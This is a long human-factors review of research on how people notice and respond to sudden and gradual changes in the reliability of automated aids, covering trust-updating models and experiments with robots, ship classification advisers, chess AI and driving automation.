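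Larger changes made people more accurate but not faster. An ideal observer who waited for a fixed amount of evidence, with a threshold of 4.6, would need about 8 cases after a 50-point change and 32 to 35 after a 25-point one. The participants stopped after a handful of picks either way. They also pressed to report noticing a change at almost the same time whether or not one had occurred, at a median of 16.3 seconds with no change, 16.4 after a rise and 15.4 after a fall. These times are better read as how long people were willing to watch before answering than as how long they took to detect a change.

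Participants who took longer, on average, to declare that they understood the change were right more often, and the time they took accounted for about 44% of the variation in accuracy between people. Noticing times depended far more on the participant than on what the robot did. The direction of the change explained 0.3% of the variation in these times, and adding differences between participants brought the total to 33%.

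Furuya and colleagues had expected people to notice losses sooner than gains, since trust usually changes more after failures than after successes. People took a median of four picks to notice falls and five to notice rises, a small difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison was fair because the reliability levels of 25%, 50% and 75% are symmetrical, so every rise has a matching fall that is equally easy to detect, which is not true of aids that start near 90%. But 20 participants are too few to rule out a modest difference. The robot is also an odd aid at 25% reliability, since it puts three in four objects into the wrong one of two bins and a user would do better by reversing its choices.

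Furuya and colleagues compared participants with someone who simply counts the robot's successes. To detect a rise in its success rate from 50% to 75%, this person could watch six picks and report a rise after four or more successes. This rule would catch 83% of real improvements, whereas participants were right in only 50% of those trials. However, the comparison ignores false alarms. A robot still at 50% also gets at least four of six picks right in 34% of runs. The rule given for a fall from 75% to 50%, at most five successes in seven picks, is worse because it would report a fall in more than half of the runs in which nothing had changed.

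A fairer benchmark averages the counter's accuracy over every case that could have occurred. When the robot starts at 50%, the counter answers "fell" after two or fewer successes in six, "no change" after exactly three, and "rose" after four or more. It is right 83% of the time after a fall or a rise and 31% of the time when nothing has changed, an average of 66% over the three cases. Participants averaged 40% on the same cases, so they did fall short, but by less than the original comparison implies. The counter is also given the exact starting level and the levels that could follow, while participants had to rely on their own impressions of both.

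Most of the errors in this experiment therefore resulted from the decision to stop so early. Six or seven picks are too few to reliably tell a 50% success rate from a 75% one. Someone who counted successes and wanted few false alarms could report a fall from 75% only after three or fewer successes in seven picks. They would still wrongly report a fall in 7% of runs where the rate hadn't changed, and they would miss half of the real falls to 50%.

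### What participants knew in advance

The scratch inspectors seemed to gather evidence over dozens of trials, while Furuya's participants seemed to decide after half a dozen. The tasks may explain some of this difference. The inspectors had a fixed run of 100 trials, and pressing the button was only one of their jobs. Furuya's participants only had to watch and answer, and their answer ended the trial.

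The people watching the robot may also have known its starting reliability less well than the scratch inspectors knew theirs. The inspectors usually had at least 60 training trials, while the robot's watchers decided for themselves when they had seen enough, and the researchers did not record how long that took. The length of this first period probably matters. *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments* found that listeners were better at detecting a change in the statistics of a sound when they had heard the original for longer, though they needed less time with it when the change was larger. Someone who decides after five picks that the robot is right about half the time has a poor baseline for judging the next five.

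In other respects the two experiments are alike, and both differ from ordinary work. The researchers told participants to look for a change, and two thirds of the main trials in each experiment contained one. Participants also knew the change could begin only at the start of the monitored phase or just after their own button press, so they could compare the aid's performance before and after that point. An inspector checking boards at work gets no such prompt. She would probably take longer than the scratch inspectors to notice a real fall in reliability, and would probably raise fewer false alarms. Neither experiment had a group that used the aid without being asked to watch it, so the results don't show how large these differences would be.

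The changes were also sudden. A gradually clouding lens would give the inspector little evidence at first and no obvious point at which to start comparing. If she judged the program against its performance on the last few dozen boards, her baseline would decline too. Experiments comparing gradual and sudden changes are needed to find out how much this delays her in noticing.

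## How people update their estimate of reliability

People can adapt to a change in an aid's reliability without deciding that it has changed. The inspector may lower her estimate of the program's reliability a little after each mistake and raise it a little after each correct answer. To track this, researchers need her estimate after every board. Strickland and colleagues used such estimates from the ship experiments to compare seven models of how people learn about reliability.

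### Estimates after every ship

The experiments involved 260 students. For each ship, a student used a set of rules to classify it as one of six types, rated their confidence, saw the adviser's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then saw the correct answer and gave an estimate on the slider. The slider reset to 50% each time, so students had to move it even if their opinion had not changed.

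In one experiment, the adviser's reliability changed from either 90% or 60% to 75% after 40 ships. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) reported the other two experiments in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*. Each student in these classified 160 ships. In one, reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. Some students started at the high level and others at the low one, while a third group had a 75% reliable adviser throughout. In the other, reliability dipped temporarily to 70%, 50% or 30% and was back at 90% for the last 80 ships.

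On average, students' estimates moved towards the adviser's actual reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. Students who had seen the adviser at a low level of reliability still gave lower estimates when it was reliable again. Estimates were also much higher just after a correct answer than just after a mistake.

Students expected less of the adviser after it made a mistake, which was unhelpful in these experiments. During the 90% phases of the dip experiment, the adviser made exactly one mistake in each batch of ten ships, so after that mistake it was certain to be right for the rest of the batch. Lowering expectations after a mistake makes more sense where mistakes tend to come in runs.

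Hutchinson and colleagues also looked at whether students took the advice. Students accepted more of it when they thought the adviser was more reliable than they were themselves. After they experienced low reliability, however, their estimates of reliability and their acceptance of advice diverged.

### Rules for revising an estimate

The simplest model that Strickland and colleagues tested gives every past outcome the same weight. It is the Bayesian solution for an aid whose reliability never changes. After n cases, of which the aid got k right, the estimate is

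$$r_n = \frac{p + k}{p + q + n}$$

where p and q represent the person's starting opinion, as if they had already seen p correct answers and q mistakes. This estimate becomes harder to move as experience builds up. If p is 9 and q is 1, a mistake after 40 boards at 90% lowers the inspector's estimate by 1.8 points, but the same mistake after 400 boards lowers it by only 0.2.

The delta rule keeps the size of the adjustments from shrinking. With x as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, and α as the learning rate,

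$$r_t = r_{t-1} + \alpha\,(x_t - r_{t-1})$$

If the learning rate is 0.03 and the estimate is 90%, a mistake lowers the estimate by 2.7 points and a correct answer raises it by 0.3. The mistake has nine times the effect because it is nine times as surprising, so people can react strongly to failures without being biased towards bad news. The rule also gives each outcome 3% less weight than the one after it, so the outcome from 23 boards ago counts about half as much as the latest.

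The two-speed delta rule, which Strickland and colleagues call "two-kernel", runs a slow estimate s and a fast estimate f side by side:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \alpha_{\text{slow}}(x_t - s_{t-1}), \qquad f_t = f_{t-1} + \alpha_{\text{fast}}(x_t - f_{t-1})$$

$$r_t = \begin{cases} f_t & \text{if } |f_t - s_t| > T \\ s_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The person normally uses the slow estimate. When the slow and fast estimates differ by more than a threshold T, conditions may have changed, so the person uses the fast one.

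In three further models, people consult memories of particular outcomes. In one, a student recalls a single outcome, usually a recent one, and judges by that alone. In another, the student goes by either the latest outcome or the average of all of them. In the third, contingent sampling, students look for patterns. After a correct answer and then a mistake, for instance, they recall earlier occasions with the same sequence and expect whatever came next.

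The change-point model comes from Gallistel and colleagues, who summed it up as "if it ain't broke, don't fix it". In this model, a person keeps the same estimate of the aid's reliability until the evidence against it passes a threshold. They then decide that reliability changed at some earlier moment, ignore everything before it and make a new estimate from the outcomes since then. They can also later conclude that this change never happened.

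### Which rules fitted the students

Strickland and colleagues fitted each model to each student's series of estimates, after excluding 20 students who did not seem to be engaging with the slider. They also fitted a baseline model in which the student never learns and gives noisy versions of one fixed estimate. They compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures how poorly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for each of its adjustable parameters.

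The two-speed rule fit best in seven of the eight groups. In the remaining group, which started at 55% and alternated, the model that recalls one recent outcome fit best, but only because of one student who answered unusually. Without that student, the two-speed rule fit best there too. An ordinary delta rule fit fairly well in every group but could not match both the slow movement of the estimates from batch to batch and the effect of the latest outcome. A learning rate low enough to match the slow movement gave the latest outcome too little weight, and a higher rate worsened the fit to the slow movement.

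Across the groups, the average slow learning rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, and the average fast rate was between 0.11 and 0.44. Slow rates this low are enough to explain why estimates never caught up with the adviser's actual reliability. Students whose adviser alternated from a high start had an average starting estimate of 74% and an average slow rate of 0.03. With those values, a slow estimate would end the four phases at about 89%, 65%, 86% and 64%, while the adviser's actual reliability was 95%, 55%, 95% and 55%. The estimate would also stay too low for a while after each period of low reliability, so the lasting effect of low reliability does not by itself show that students held the failures against the adviser.

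The equal-weight average and contingent sampling both did poorly. The average cannot give the latest outcome extra influence. Contingent sampling failed because the adviser got a fixed number of ships right in each batch, which made a correct answer slightly more likely after a mistake. If students had learned this pattern, they would have raised their estimates after mistakes, but they lowered them.

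Individual students differed widely. For 83% of them, one model was clearly better than the others, but it was often not the model that was best for their group. Among that 83%, the two-speed rule was best for 17% to 48%, depending on the group. The change-point model was best for 37% of those who alternated from a high start, the same share as the two-speed rule. Those students reacted little to the latest outcome but still followed the longer changes.

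In the dip experiment, the no-learning baseline was the best fit for more students when reliability fell less. Among clearly classified students, the share was 4% when reliability fell to 30%, 26% when it fell to 50% and 47% when it fell to 70%. Some of the 47% may not have been trying to learn, but others may have been learning too slowly for the analysis to detect. At the group's average slow rate of 0.01, a 20-point dip lasting 40 ships would lower an estimate by less than 7 points, which is smaller than the random scatter of about 11 points in students' answers.

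The way people give their estimates can also affect which model seems right. In the study by Gallistel and colleagues, the slider stayed where the participant had last left it. Making a small adjustment took more effort than leaving it alone, which may have produced the long flat stretches and sudden jumps that the change-point model describes. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, found that accurate stepwise updating depends on what people know about the task beforehand and on how they respond. The ship experiments avoided the problem by resetting the slider to 50% each time, though this may have pulled estimates towards the middle.

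All of these models treat every error the same way. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026), published in *Human Factors*, varied how noticeable a decision aid's errors were and how much experience people had with the aid. It assessed how sensitive people's estimates were to the aid's reliability and how well calibrated those estimates were. To represent an effect of error type, the delta rule would need a higher learning rate for obvious errors than for subtle ones.

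### The gap after a step and during a drift

The delta rule predicts how the inspector's estimate would respond to a sudden or a gradual fall in her program's reliability from 90% to 70%. Suppose she sees every outcome, starts with a correct estimate of 90% and has a learning rate of 0.03. When the new lamps cut reliability overnight, her estimate is 20 points too high. On average she closes 3% of the remaining gap with each board, so the gap halves about every 23 boards.

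When the lens clouds over, reliability falls by 0.1 points per board and the gap starts at zero. The gap grows to a little over 3 points, where the 3% of it that she closes with each board equals the 0.1 points that reliability loses. It then stays at that size for as long as the drift continues. The gap after the step is larger than the gap during the drift for about the first 65 boards, and smaller after that.

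The table shows the same calculation for a learning rate of 0.01 and for an equal-weight average that already includes 400 boards at 90%. Each figure is the average number of points by which she overestimates the program.

| Updating rule | Step, board 50 | Drift, board 50 | Step, board 200 | Drift, board 200 | Gaps equal at |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Learning rate 0.03 | 4.4 | 2.5 | below 0.1 | 3.2 | board 65 |
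| Learning rate 0.01 | 12.1 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 8.6 | board 110 |
| Equal weights after 400 good boards | 17.8 | 4.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | board 166 |

With a rate of 0.01, the gap after the step takes 69 boards to halve, and a drift that continued indefinitely would hold the gap at about 10 points. With the equal-weight average, the gap after the step takes 400 boards to halve, as many as the good record contained, and a longer good record would delay it further.

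The drift misleads her for longer than the step only if small errors matter. At a learning rate of 0.03, her estimate is more than 2 points too high for 75 boards after the step, compared with 184 boards during and just after the drift. If only errors above 5 points matter, her estimate is off by that much for 45 boards after the step and never during the drift. Her errors add up to about 650 points in both cases, but the step concentrates them in the first hundred boards, while the drift spreads them over more than two hundred. Any path from 90% to 70% gives the same total, because each small loss of reliability creates its own gap, which then fades at the same rate.

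The 3-point gap would also be hard to see in any one person, because chance runs of right and wrong answers make an estimate with a learning rate of 0.03 vary by about 4 points at 90% reliability and 6 points at 70%. A higher rate would shorten the lag but increase this variation. When reliability drifts as fast as it does with the clouding lens, a rate of about 0.03 gives the smallest average squared error, so an inspector with that rate would gain little from a different fixed rate.

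Her errors are larger if she sees fewer outcomes. When somebody tests only one board in ten, her estimate at board 200 is about 15 points too high during the drift and 11 points too high after the step, even with a learning rate of 0.03.

### Why single mistakes move people more than slow trends

The fast estimate in the two-speed rule is poorly suited to slow trends, so it does not solve the problem of lag. Students who had the 75% reliable adviser throughout had an average slow rate of 0.01, an average fast rate of 0.44 and an average threshold of 31 points. Suppose an inspector with these values has both estimates at 90%. One mistake lowers the slow estimate to 89% and the fast one to 50%. The 39-point difference exceeds her threshold, so she uses the fast estimate and thinks the program is right only half the time. If the next board is correct, the fast estimate rises to 72%, the difference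 falls below the threshold, and she returns to the slow estimate of 89%.

In the first experiment, the high-reliability group's averages were slightly less reactive, with rates of 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold was again 31 points. At these rates, one mistake separates the two averages by 29 points, and a second within the next three boards would push the gap past the threshold.

The clouding lens lowers reliability too gradually to have this effect. With rates of 0.03 and 0.35, the two estimates stay only about 3 points apart on average, far below the threshold. Even an overnight fall from 90% to 70% separates them by at most 15 points on average, whereas a fall from 90% to 30% separates them by about 45. The fast estimate therefore responds dependably to a collapse in reliability. During a slow decline, it takes over only when mistakes happen to cluster, and it is then too low for a board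 or two. Mistakes cluster more often as the program gets worse, but they also cluster while it is working normally.

Changes in reliability are hard to detect partly because each outcome is either right or wrong. To someone who expects 90% reliability, every mistake is a 90-point surprise, whether or not anything has changed. Surprise is more informative when people track a quantity that can change by large or small amounts. In *A New Explanation for the Frog-in-the-Pan Phenomenon*, participants' learning rate was 0.165 higher when a target value changed suddenly than when it changed progressively, and large prediction errors mostly occurred after sudden changes. An inspector might notice a sudden change in the same way if she could see a score for image sharpness, which would give her a clearer signal than the program's right and wrong answers.

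People may use much the same learning process for both kinds of change. *Learning in a changing environment* reports three experiments in which people learned to predict outcomes from several cues while the relation between cues and outcomes changed. Participants responded to both abrupt and gradual changes, and the researchers found no evidence that they adapted in qualitatively different ways. The delta rule would still produce different errors in the two cases.

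Research on memory gives some reason to expect sudden and gradual changes to have different effects. *Statistical Computations Underlying the Dynamics of Memory Updating* describes an experiment in which people reached for a target while the researchers rotated what they saw, either all at once or gradually. When the rotation ended, people who had experienced the sudden version made smaller errors in the opposite direction than those who had experienced the gradual one. They may have formed a separate memory for the rotated conditions and kept the old one intact, whereas gradual rotation altered the old memory itself. If beliefs about aids worked like this, the inspector would quickly regain her old opinion of the program once somebody took away the new lamps. The dips in the ship experiments were also sudden and temporary, yet students' estimates remained lower afterwards, which counts against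 a simple switch back to the old belief.

A person's learning rate can also change with the environment. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, people learned to use higher rates in a volatile environment than in a stable one, even when the two alternated at random from trial to trial. An inspector who knows that one program gets frequent updates and another never changes could learn to revise her opinion of the first more readily.

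### Overreaction and underreaction

How much one mistake should change someone's estimate of reliability depends on how strongly the mistake indicates that reliability has changed and how often such changes happen. In *Detecting Regime Shifts*, Massey and Wu (2005) tested whether people take both into account. They proposed that people respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produces them, a tendency they called system neglect.

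Forty participants watched a computer draw coloured balls, starting from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue balls. After each of ten draws, participants estimated the probability that the switch had already happened. They knew the proportion of the majority colour in each urn, which ranged from 60% to 90%, and the chance of a switch before each draw, which ranged from 2% to 20%.

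The correct answer varies greatly between these conditions. After two blue balls, the probability that a switch has already happened is 17% if the urns are 60:40 and the chance of a switch on each draw is 5%, but 92% if the urns are 90:10 and the chance is 20%. Someone who answered 60% in both cases would overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

Participants adjusted to the conditions, but not enough. In the model that Massey and Wu fitted to their answers, participants treated a blue ball that was 1.5 times as likely to come from the blue urn as if it were about twice as likely. They treated one that was nine times as likely as if it were only five or six times as likely. They also behaved as though switches were more common than they were when the chance of a switch was 2%, and less common when it was 20%.

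The raw revisions are less clear-cut. With the most informative balls and the most frequent switches, a blue ball raised the median estimate by 11.6 points when it should have raised it by 23.1. With the least informative balls and the rarest switches, it raised the estimate by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. People underreacted in both conditions, but the shortfall was larger in points in the first condition and larger as a share of the correct revision in the second.

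A larger experiment gives firmer support. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) assigned each of 240 students to one condition for 20 rounds. Students overreacted in the noisiest and most stable conditions and underreacted most in the precise, changeable ones. Li and colleagues also cite Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, who found system neglect when the quantity people were tracking changed continuously, which is closer to drift.

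For an aid, the system consists of its usual error rate and how often its reliability changes. A mistake is strong evidence that reliability has dropped if the program is normally right 99% of the time, but weak evidence if it is normally right 75% of the time. System neglect implies that people will treat these two mistakes too similarly, making them relatively more prone to wrongly conclude that the 75% program has become less reliable. In the scratch-inspection experiment, participants made more false reports when the program started at 75% reliability, which fits this pattern, although the experiment did not test system neglect directly.

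The students in Li and colleagues' study improved only modestly with practice. They were shown after every round whether and when the switch had occurred, yet the same pattern of over- and underreaction remained in the last four rounds. Most of the improvement came in conditions with highly informative balls. An inspector gets less feedback than the students did, since she may never find out on which board the program began to get worse.

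## Trust after a sharp drop in reliability

Research on how trust changes as a machine fails and recovers goes back to an experiment Lee and Moray published in 1992. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill bacteria, and chose between automatic and manual control. The plant developed faults of different sizes, some affecting a single run and others lasting from one run to the next.

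Operators' trust did not depend only on the latest run. The effects of both single and lasting faults spread over several runs, according to the dissertation that Lee (1992) published as *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Lee and Moray described this with a time-series equation, which they called a trust transfer function. In general form it is

$$T_t = \phi T_{t-1} + a_0 P_t + a_1 P_{t-1} + b_0 F_t + b_1 F_{t-1} + e_t$$

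Here T is the trust rating in run t, and φ is the share of the previous run's trust that carries over. P is how well the operator and the plant performed together, F is the fault, which lowers trust, and e is random variation. The terms for the previous run allow its performance and fault to affect current trust directly, as well as through the trust carried over.

As a hypothetical example, suppose φ is 0.6, so that 60% of a loss of trust carries over to the next run, and each run with a fault lowers trust by 10 points. If everything else stays the same, a single fault leaves trust 10 points below normal in that run, then 6, 3.6 and 2.2 points below in the next three. If the fault lasts, trust is also 10 points below normal in the first run, but the gap then grows to 16, 19.6 and 21.8 points and levels off at 25, because each run takes off another 10 points before the earlier loss has faded.

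Because P covers the operator and the plant together, trust can also recover while a fault persists. An operator who learns to work around a weak pump brings output back up, and trust rises even though the pump is still weak. Rising trust therefore does not prove that the machine has improved.

In Lee's later experiments, operators' use of the automatic controllers depended on both their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A time-series model that included trust, self-confidence and each operator's habitual preference accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of three controllers. Operators also checked the automation more often when they did not trust it.

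### Failures that pass

After an isolated failure, a few successes can restore people's good opinion of a robot. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to 5, counting confidence as positive for bets on the robot and negative for bets on the coin.

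The first video showed a failure, a success, or a failure immediately followed by a success. After a failure alone, the score fell by 1.6 points on average. It fell most, by 3.4 points, when the robot pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, and by 2.5 points when the robot froze. It fell by only 0.7 points when the robot put a stapler in the bin instead of the bottle. The evidence that some kinds of failure lowered the score more than others was weak after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

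When the robot failed and then succeeded in the same video, the score rose by 0.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the failure, compared with 1.3 points when the robot only succeeded. Violette and colleagues found no significant difference among these groups, but with about 30 people in each, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

Everyone then watched two more successes, after which 95% of participants favoured the robot with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had shown only a failure still gave it a lower average score than the rest (3.88 compared with 4.58), but they had also seen one fewer success. Someone with no prior opinion who weighed every outcome equally would estimate the robot's reliability at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 67% after one failure and three successes. The gap may therefore come from the missing success rather than a lasting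 effect of the failure.

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had 40 drivers watch online videos in a simulator while automation drove the car on a motorway. On one drive, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds but otherwise drove normally. Drivers rated their trust aloud eight times during the drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Drivers' trust fell by about a third on average after a failure. Ebinger and colleagues traced the recovery in the 20 drivers who still had most of the drive ahead of them. Their trust fell at once and recovered fully over several ratings. Eye-tracking glasses showed that they watched the road more when the failures began and went back to their videos without a similar delay, although the researchers measured attention in one-minute blocks and may have missed a short delay.

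Reliability can also stay low for many cases before it recovers. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, had people examine simulated medical X-rays with support that was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust ratings, reliance on the support and perceived reliability all rose, fell and recovered. Some participants thought the support came from an AI system, and others thought it came from a human expert or a human novice. The study found no difference in forgiveness between the AI and the humans, although earlier research had suggested that people expect machines to be perfect, which might make them less forgiving when a machine fails. Participants trusted the AI less than the expert throughout.

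Recovery was less complete in the ship experiments, where students' estimates stayed lower after the adviser returned to 90% reliability. This may be because the ship adviser kept making a mistake in every batch of ten, whereas Rieger's participants saw no further mistakes once the support had recovered. People may regain trust more easily in an aid that stops failing altogether than in one that returns to an ordinary error rate.

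People who operate a robot can respond to a drop in its reliability by taking over some of its work. In the 2012 experiment by Desai and colleagues, periods of low reliability changed operators' trust and how often and when they switched between the robot's levels of autonomy. Describing the team's later work in *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco represents trust over a whole run as the area under the trust curve, which reflects both how far trust fell and how long it stayed low. Yanco also reports that telling operators how confident the robot was in its own performance led them to allocate control better but increased their workload, and did not change their trust.

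### A drop that lasts

*Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports on a much larger drop that lasted until the end of the session. A hundred people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 chess problems with suggestions from an AI system. For 50 of them, the AI was 80% accurate on the first 20 problems and 20% accurate on the last 10. For the other 50, its accuracy rose from 20% to 80%. Nobody told either group that the AI's performance would change.

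*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Every problem was a position in which a player could force checkmate in four moves, which kept the difficulty similar. Participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and then made their final move. Good suggestions were the best move available, according to a strong chess program, and bad ones were the seventh best, which always left the player at a disadvantage. Participants then learned whether their final move was advantageous, and rated how good they and the AI were at making chess moves. They gained or lost five points each time, and a total above 40 earned a cash prize.

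Liu reanalysed these data to see how much of their performance people retained after the AI got worse. The table shows results for the group whose AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

| Problems | AI accuracy | Good final moves | Shortfall from problems 11–20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 11–20 | 80% | 69.6% | – |
| 21–25 | 20% | 20.8% | 70% |
| 26–30 | 20% | 32.8% | 53% |

In symbols, Liu's average shortfall, or accumulated loss, is

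$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{q_k}{q_0}\right)$$

q₀ is the proportion of good moves before the drop, qₖ is the proportion in block k afterwards, and K is the number of blocks, two in this case. The zero prevents an unusually good block from cancelling out a bad one. The shortfalls of 70% and 53% average 61.5%, so the group kept 38.5% of its earlier performance. Over the ten problems, a typical participant made about 2.7 good moves instead of the 7 expected at the earlier rate.

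The moves participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion showed no similar decline. Tiredness or harder problems would have made those moves worse too, so the collapse came from how participants used the AI's advice. In the first five problems after the drop, they performed about as well as someone who accepts every suggestion from an AI that is right one time in five. This does not prove that they accepted every suggestion, because their own skill also affected the result.

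Liu also reports that the drop cut the odds of a good final move to about a tenth, relative to the other group. That figure exaggerates the loss, because the other group's AI improved at the same point. A group whose AI stayed at 80% throughout would have been a better comparison.

Much of the early loss was hard to avoid. With the threshold of 4.6 used earlier, an ideal observer needs five or six cases to detect a fall from 80% to 20%, so the first five problems were over before even that observer could have been confident that the AI had changed. The loss on the last five problems is better evidence that people adapted too slowly. They improved by 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 19), but they still made good moves on only a third of those problems, by which time the evidence against the AI was usually strong.

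Ten problems are too few to show whether people would eventually have recovered. Liu counted a person as recovered if they scored at least 90% of their own baseline on the last five problems. Only four of the 48 people with a high enough baseline (8.3%) did so. Someone with a baseline of 70% would have needed four good moves out of five. A person who was back at 70% would manage that only about half the time, and a person still at 33% would manage it about 4% of the time. The count therefore misses many real recoveries, and some of the four people may have met the threshold by luck.

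Full recovery may also have been impossible, even in a longer experiment. The baseline of 69.6% includes the help people got from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Suppose a player who chooses alone makes a good move on half of the problems. When the AI becomes nearly useless, she does best by relying on her own judgement, but she still ends up more than a quarter below the baseline. This would count as a loss on Liu's measure even though she had responded perfectly. Researchers would also need to compare her final moves with what she could achieve alone to separate the loss of help from the harm of following bad advice.

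The accumulated loss also depends on the length of the observation period. If performance had been back at the baseline for problems 31–50, the loss over problems 21–50 would have been about 20%, compared with 61.5% over problems 21–30 alone. The choice of baseline has a smaller effect. The loss is 56% when measured against problems 1–20, in which participants made fewer good moves on average than in problems 11–20.

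### Blaming oneself for the machine's mistakes

Liu measured performance, which doesn't explain why people kept taking bad advice. Chong and colleagues found that whether people accepted suggestions depended more on their self-confidence than on their confidence in the AI. They argue that participants often blamed themselves for the AI's failures, which created a vicious cycle. A player follows a bad suggestion, sees that the move was bad and concludes that she is playing poorly. She then feels less able to overrule the next suggestion.

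The feedback made this mistake easy to make because participants learned only whether their final move was good. A player who abandoned a good move for a bad suggestion never found out that her first choice had been right. Similarly, a circuit-board inspector who sees only the final result of each inspection knows that a faulty board got through, but not whether she would have caught it unaided.

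The cycle is a plausible explanation for slow recovery, but the experiment does not prove it because Chong and colleagues measured self-confidence without manipulating it. Weaker players may both feel less confident and accept more advice, even if their confidence has no effect on their choices.

The pattern may also depend on the task. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes a related experiment in which people designed trusses (load-bearing frameworks of bars). Participants' confidence in the AI did affect whether they accepted its suggestions, and their self-confidence had the opposite effect. Their self-confidence fell both when the AI became more accurate and when it became less accurate.

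In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, robot operators also confused their own performance with the robot's. Drops in the robot's reliability changed how operators rated their own performance, and their trust in the robot depended more on their own actions than on how well it did. An operator who steers a failing robot out of trouble may therefore trust it more than its record justifies.

### One mistake or a new level

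When the inspection program passes a defective board, the inspector cannot tell whether the mistake was isolated or the program has become less reliable. Suppose that before the mistake she thought there was a 5% chance that the program's reliability had fallen from 90% to 70%. The mistake triples the odds and raises this chance to 14%. A second mistake in a row raises it to 32%, and a third to 59%. A correct answer after the first mistake would lower it from 14% to 11%.

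The right response depends on whether the program has made an isolated mistake or its reliability has dropped for a lasting period. If she is right 80% of the time by herself, she should follow the program when it is 90% reliable and trust her own judgement when it is 70% reliable. She would make about ten extra errors per hundred boards if she abandoned the program after an isolated mistake, and the same number if she kept following it after a lasting drop. If both errors are equally harmful, she should switch only when a drop is more likely than not, which here takes three mistakes in a row or a similarly bad run.

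If the program's reliability is normally 99% and might have fallen to 79%, a single mistake raises the probability that it has fallen from 5% to 53%. It can therefore be reasonable to trust an excellent aid much less after its first failure. But the mistake would not justify giving up the program, because following it would still give the user about 89 correct answers per hundred on average, compared with 80 when working alone.

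She can also check the program's answers more closely for a while. This protects her if the program has become less reliable, takes little effort if it has not, and helps her find out whether it has. The drivers in the simulator did something similar when they watched the road more during the failures and then returned to their videos. Checking helps less if she looks only at her own final answers, as the chess players had to.

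People can judge an aid afresh when they know it is new. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues asked 21 people to inspect drinking glasses with the help of a simulated quality monitor. The first monitor was right on all 30 glasses. The next three, presented in random order, were 90%, 80% and 70% reliable over 30 glasses each. Participants knew that each was a different monitor, saw the true condition of every glass and rated their trust each time.

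Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's trust ratings to run from 0 to 1. Trust in the perfect monitor reached 1 after 13 glasses, but people began at only about 0.6 with each monitor that followed it. Their trust settled after 20 to 25 glasses with the 90% and 80% monitors, and after 26 with the 70% one. Each block had only 30 glasses, which leaves little time to check that trust had settled. By the end of the blocks, average trust followed the monitors' actual reliability almost perfectly, but that result rests on four group averages, so it does not show that individuals were well calibrated.

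This adjustment was fast. Closing 90% of a gap in 22 cases requires a learning rate of about 0.1, whereas the slow rates for reliability estimates in the ship experiments averaged 0.01 to 0.04. Trust ratings and reliability estimates are different measures, but familiarity may explain some of the difference in rates. Yu and colleagues found that trust changed more slowly as people became more familiar with a monitor. If this also holds for the circuit-board inspector, her long experience with the program means she would lose trust more slowly after an overnight drop than if the supplier had told her the program was new.

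## Trust in systems that slowly decline or slowly improve

Slow changes are hard to study because an experiment must run for hundreds of cases before small losses or gains add up. Three linked experiments at Dalhousie University in Canada provide the most direct comparison of slow improvement and slow decline. Participants played soil surveyors and judged 300 images of blue and orange squares, in which one colour outnumbered the other by 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer for each image. For one group, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points every 50 images. For the other, it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

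Both staircases contain the same 75 errors, so they differ only in when the errors occur. People with the improving aid encounter 60 of the errors in the first 150 images, while people with the declining aid encounter 15.

### Three experiments with one staircase

In the first experiment of *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), 53 people used the improving aid and 45 used the declining one. Nobody learned whether their own answers or the aid's were correct. Trust in the declining aid rose slightly during the first block, when the aid made no mistakes, and fell later, as one would expect if people need time to notice a change. Trust in the improving aid also fell, along a roughly straight line (F(1, 52) = 45.29, p < .001), and did not rise even in the last block, when that aid made no mistakes.

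The decline in trust that both groups shared was larger than the difference between them. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside, was 0.238 for the change in trust over the six blocks and 0.042 for how much that change depended on whether the aid's reliability rose or fell. Some of the shared decline may have had nothing to do with reliability, since 300 nearly identical images without feedback could lower people's trust in any aid. The experiment did not include a group with a constant 75% reliable aid, which would have shown how much trust falls from tedium alone.

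With only two possible answers, a 50% reliable aid is no better than guessing. Rittenberg and colleagues therefore recruited 49 more people and started them with an aid that was 70% reliable. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off, a pattern that differed significantly from that of the group that had started at 50% (F(2.95, 295.15) = 24.29, p < .0001).

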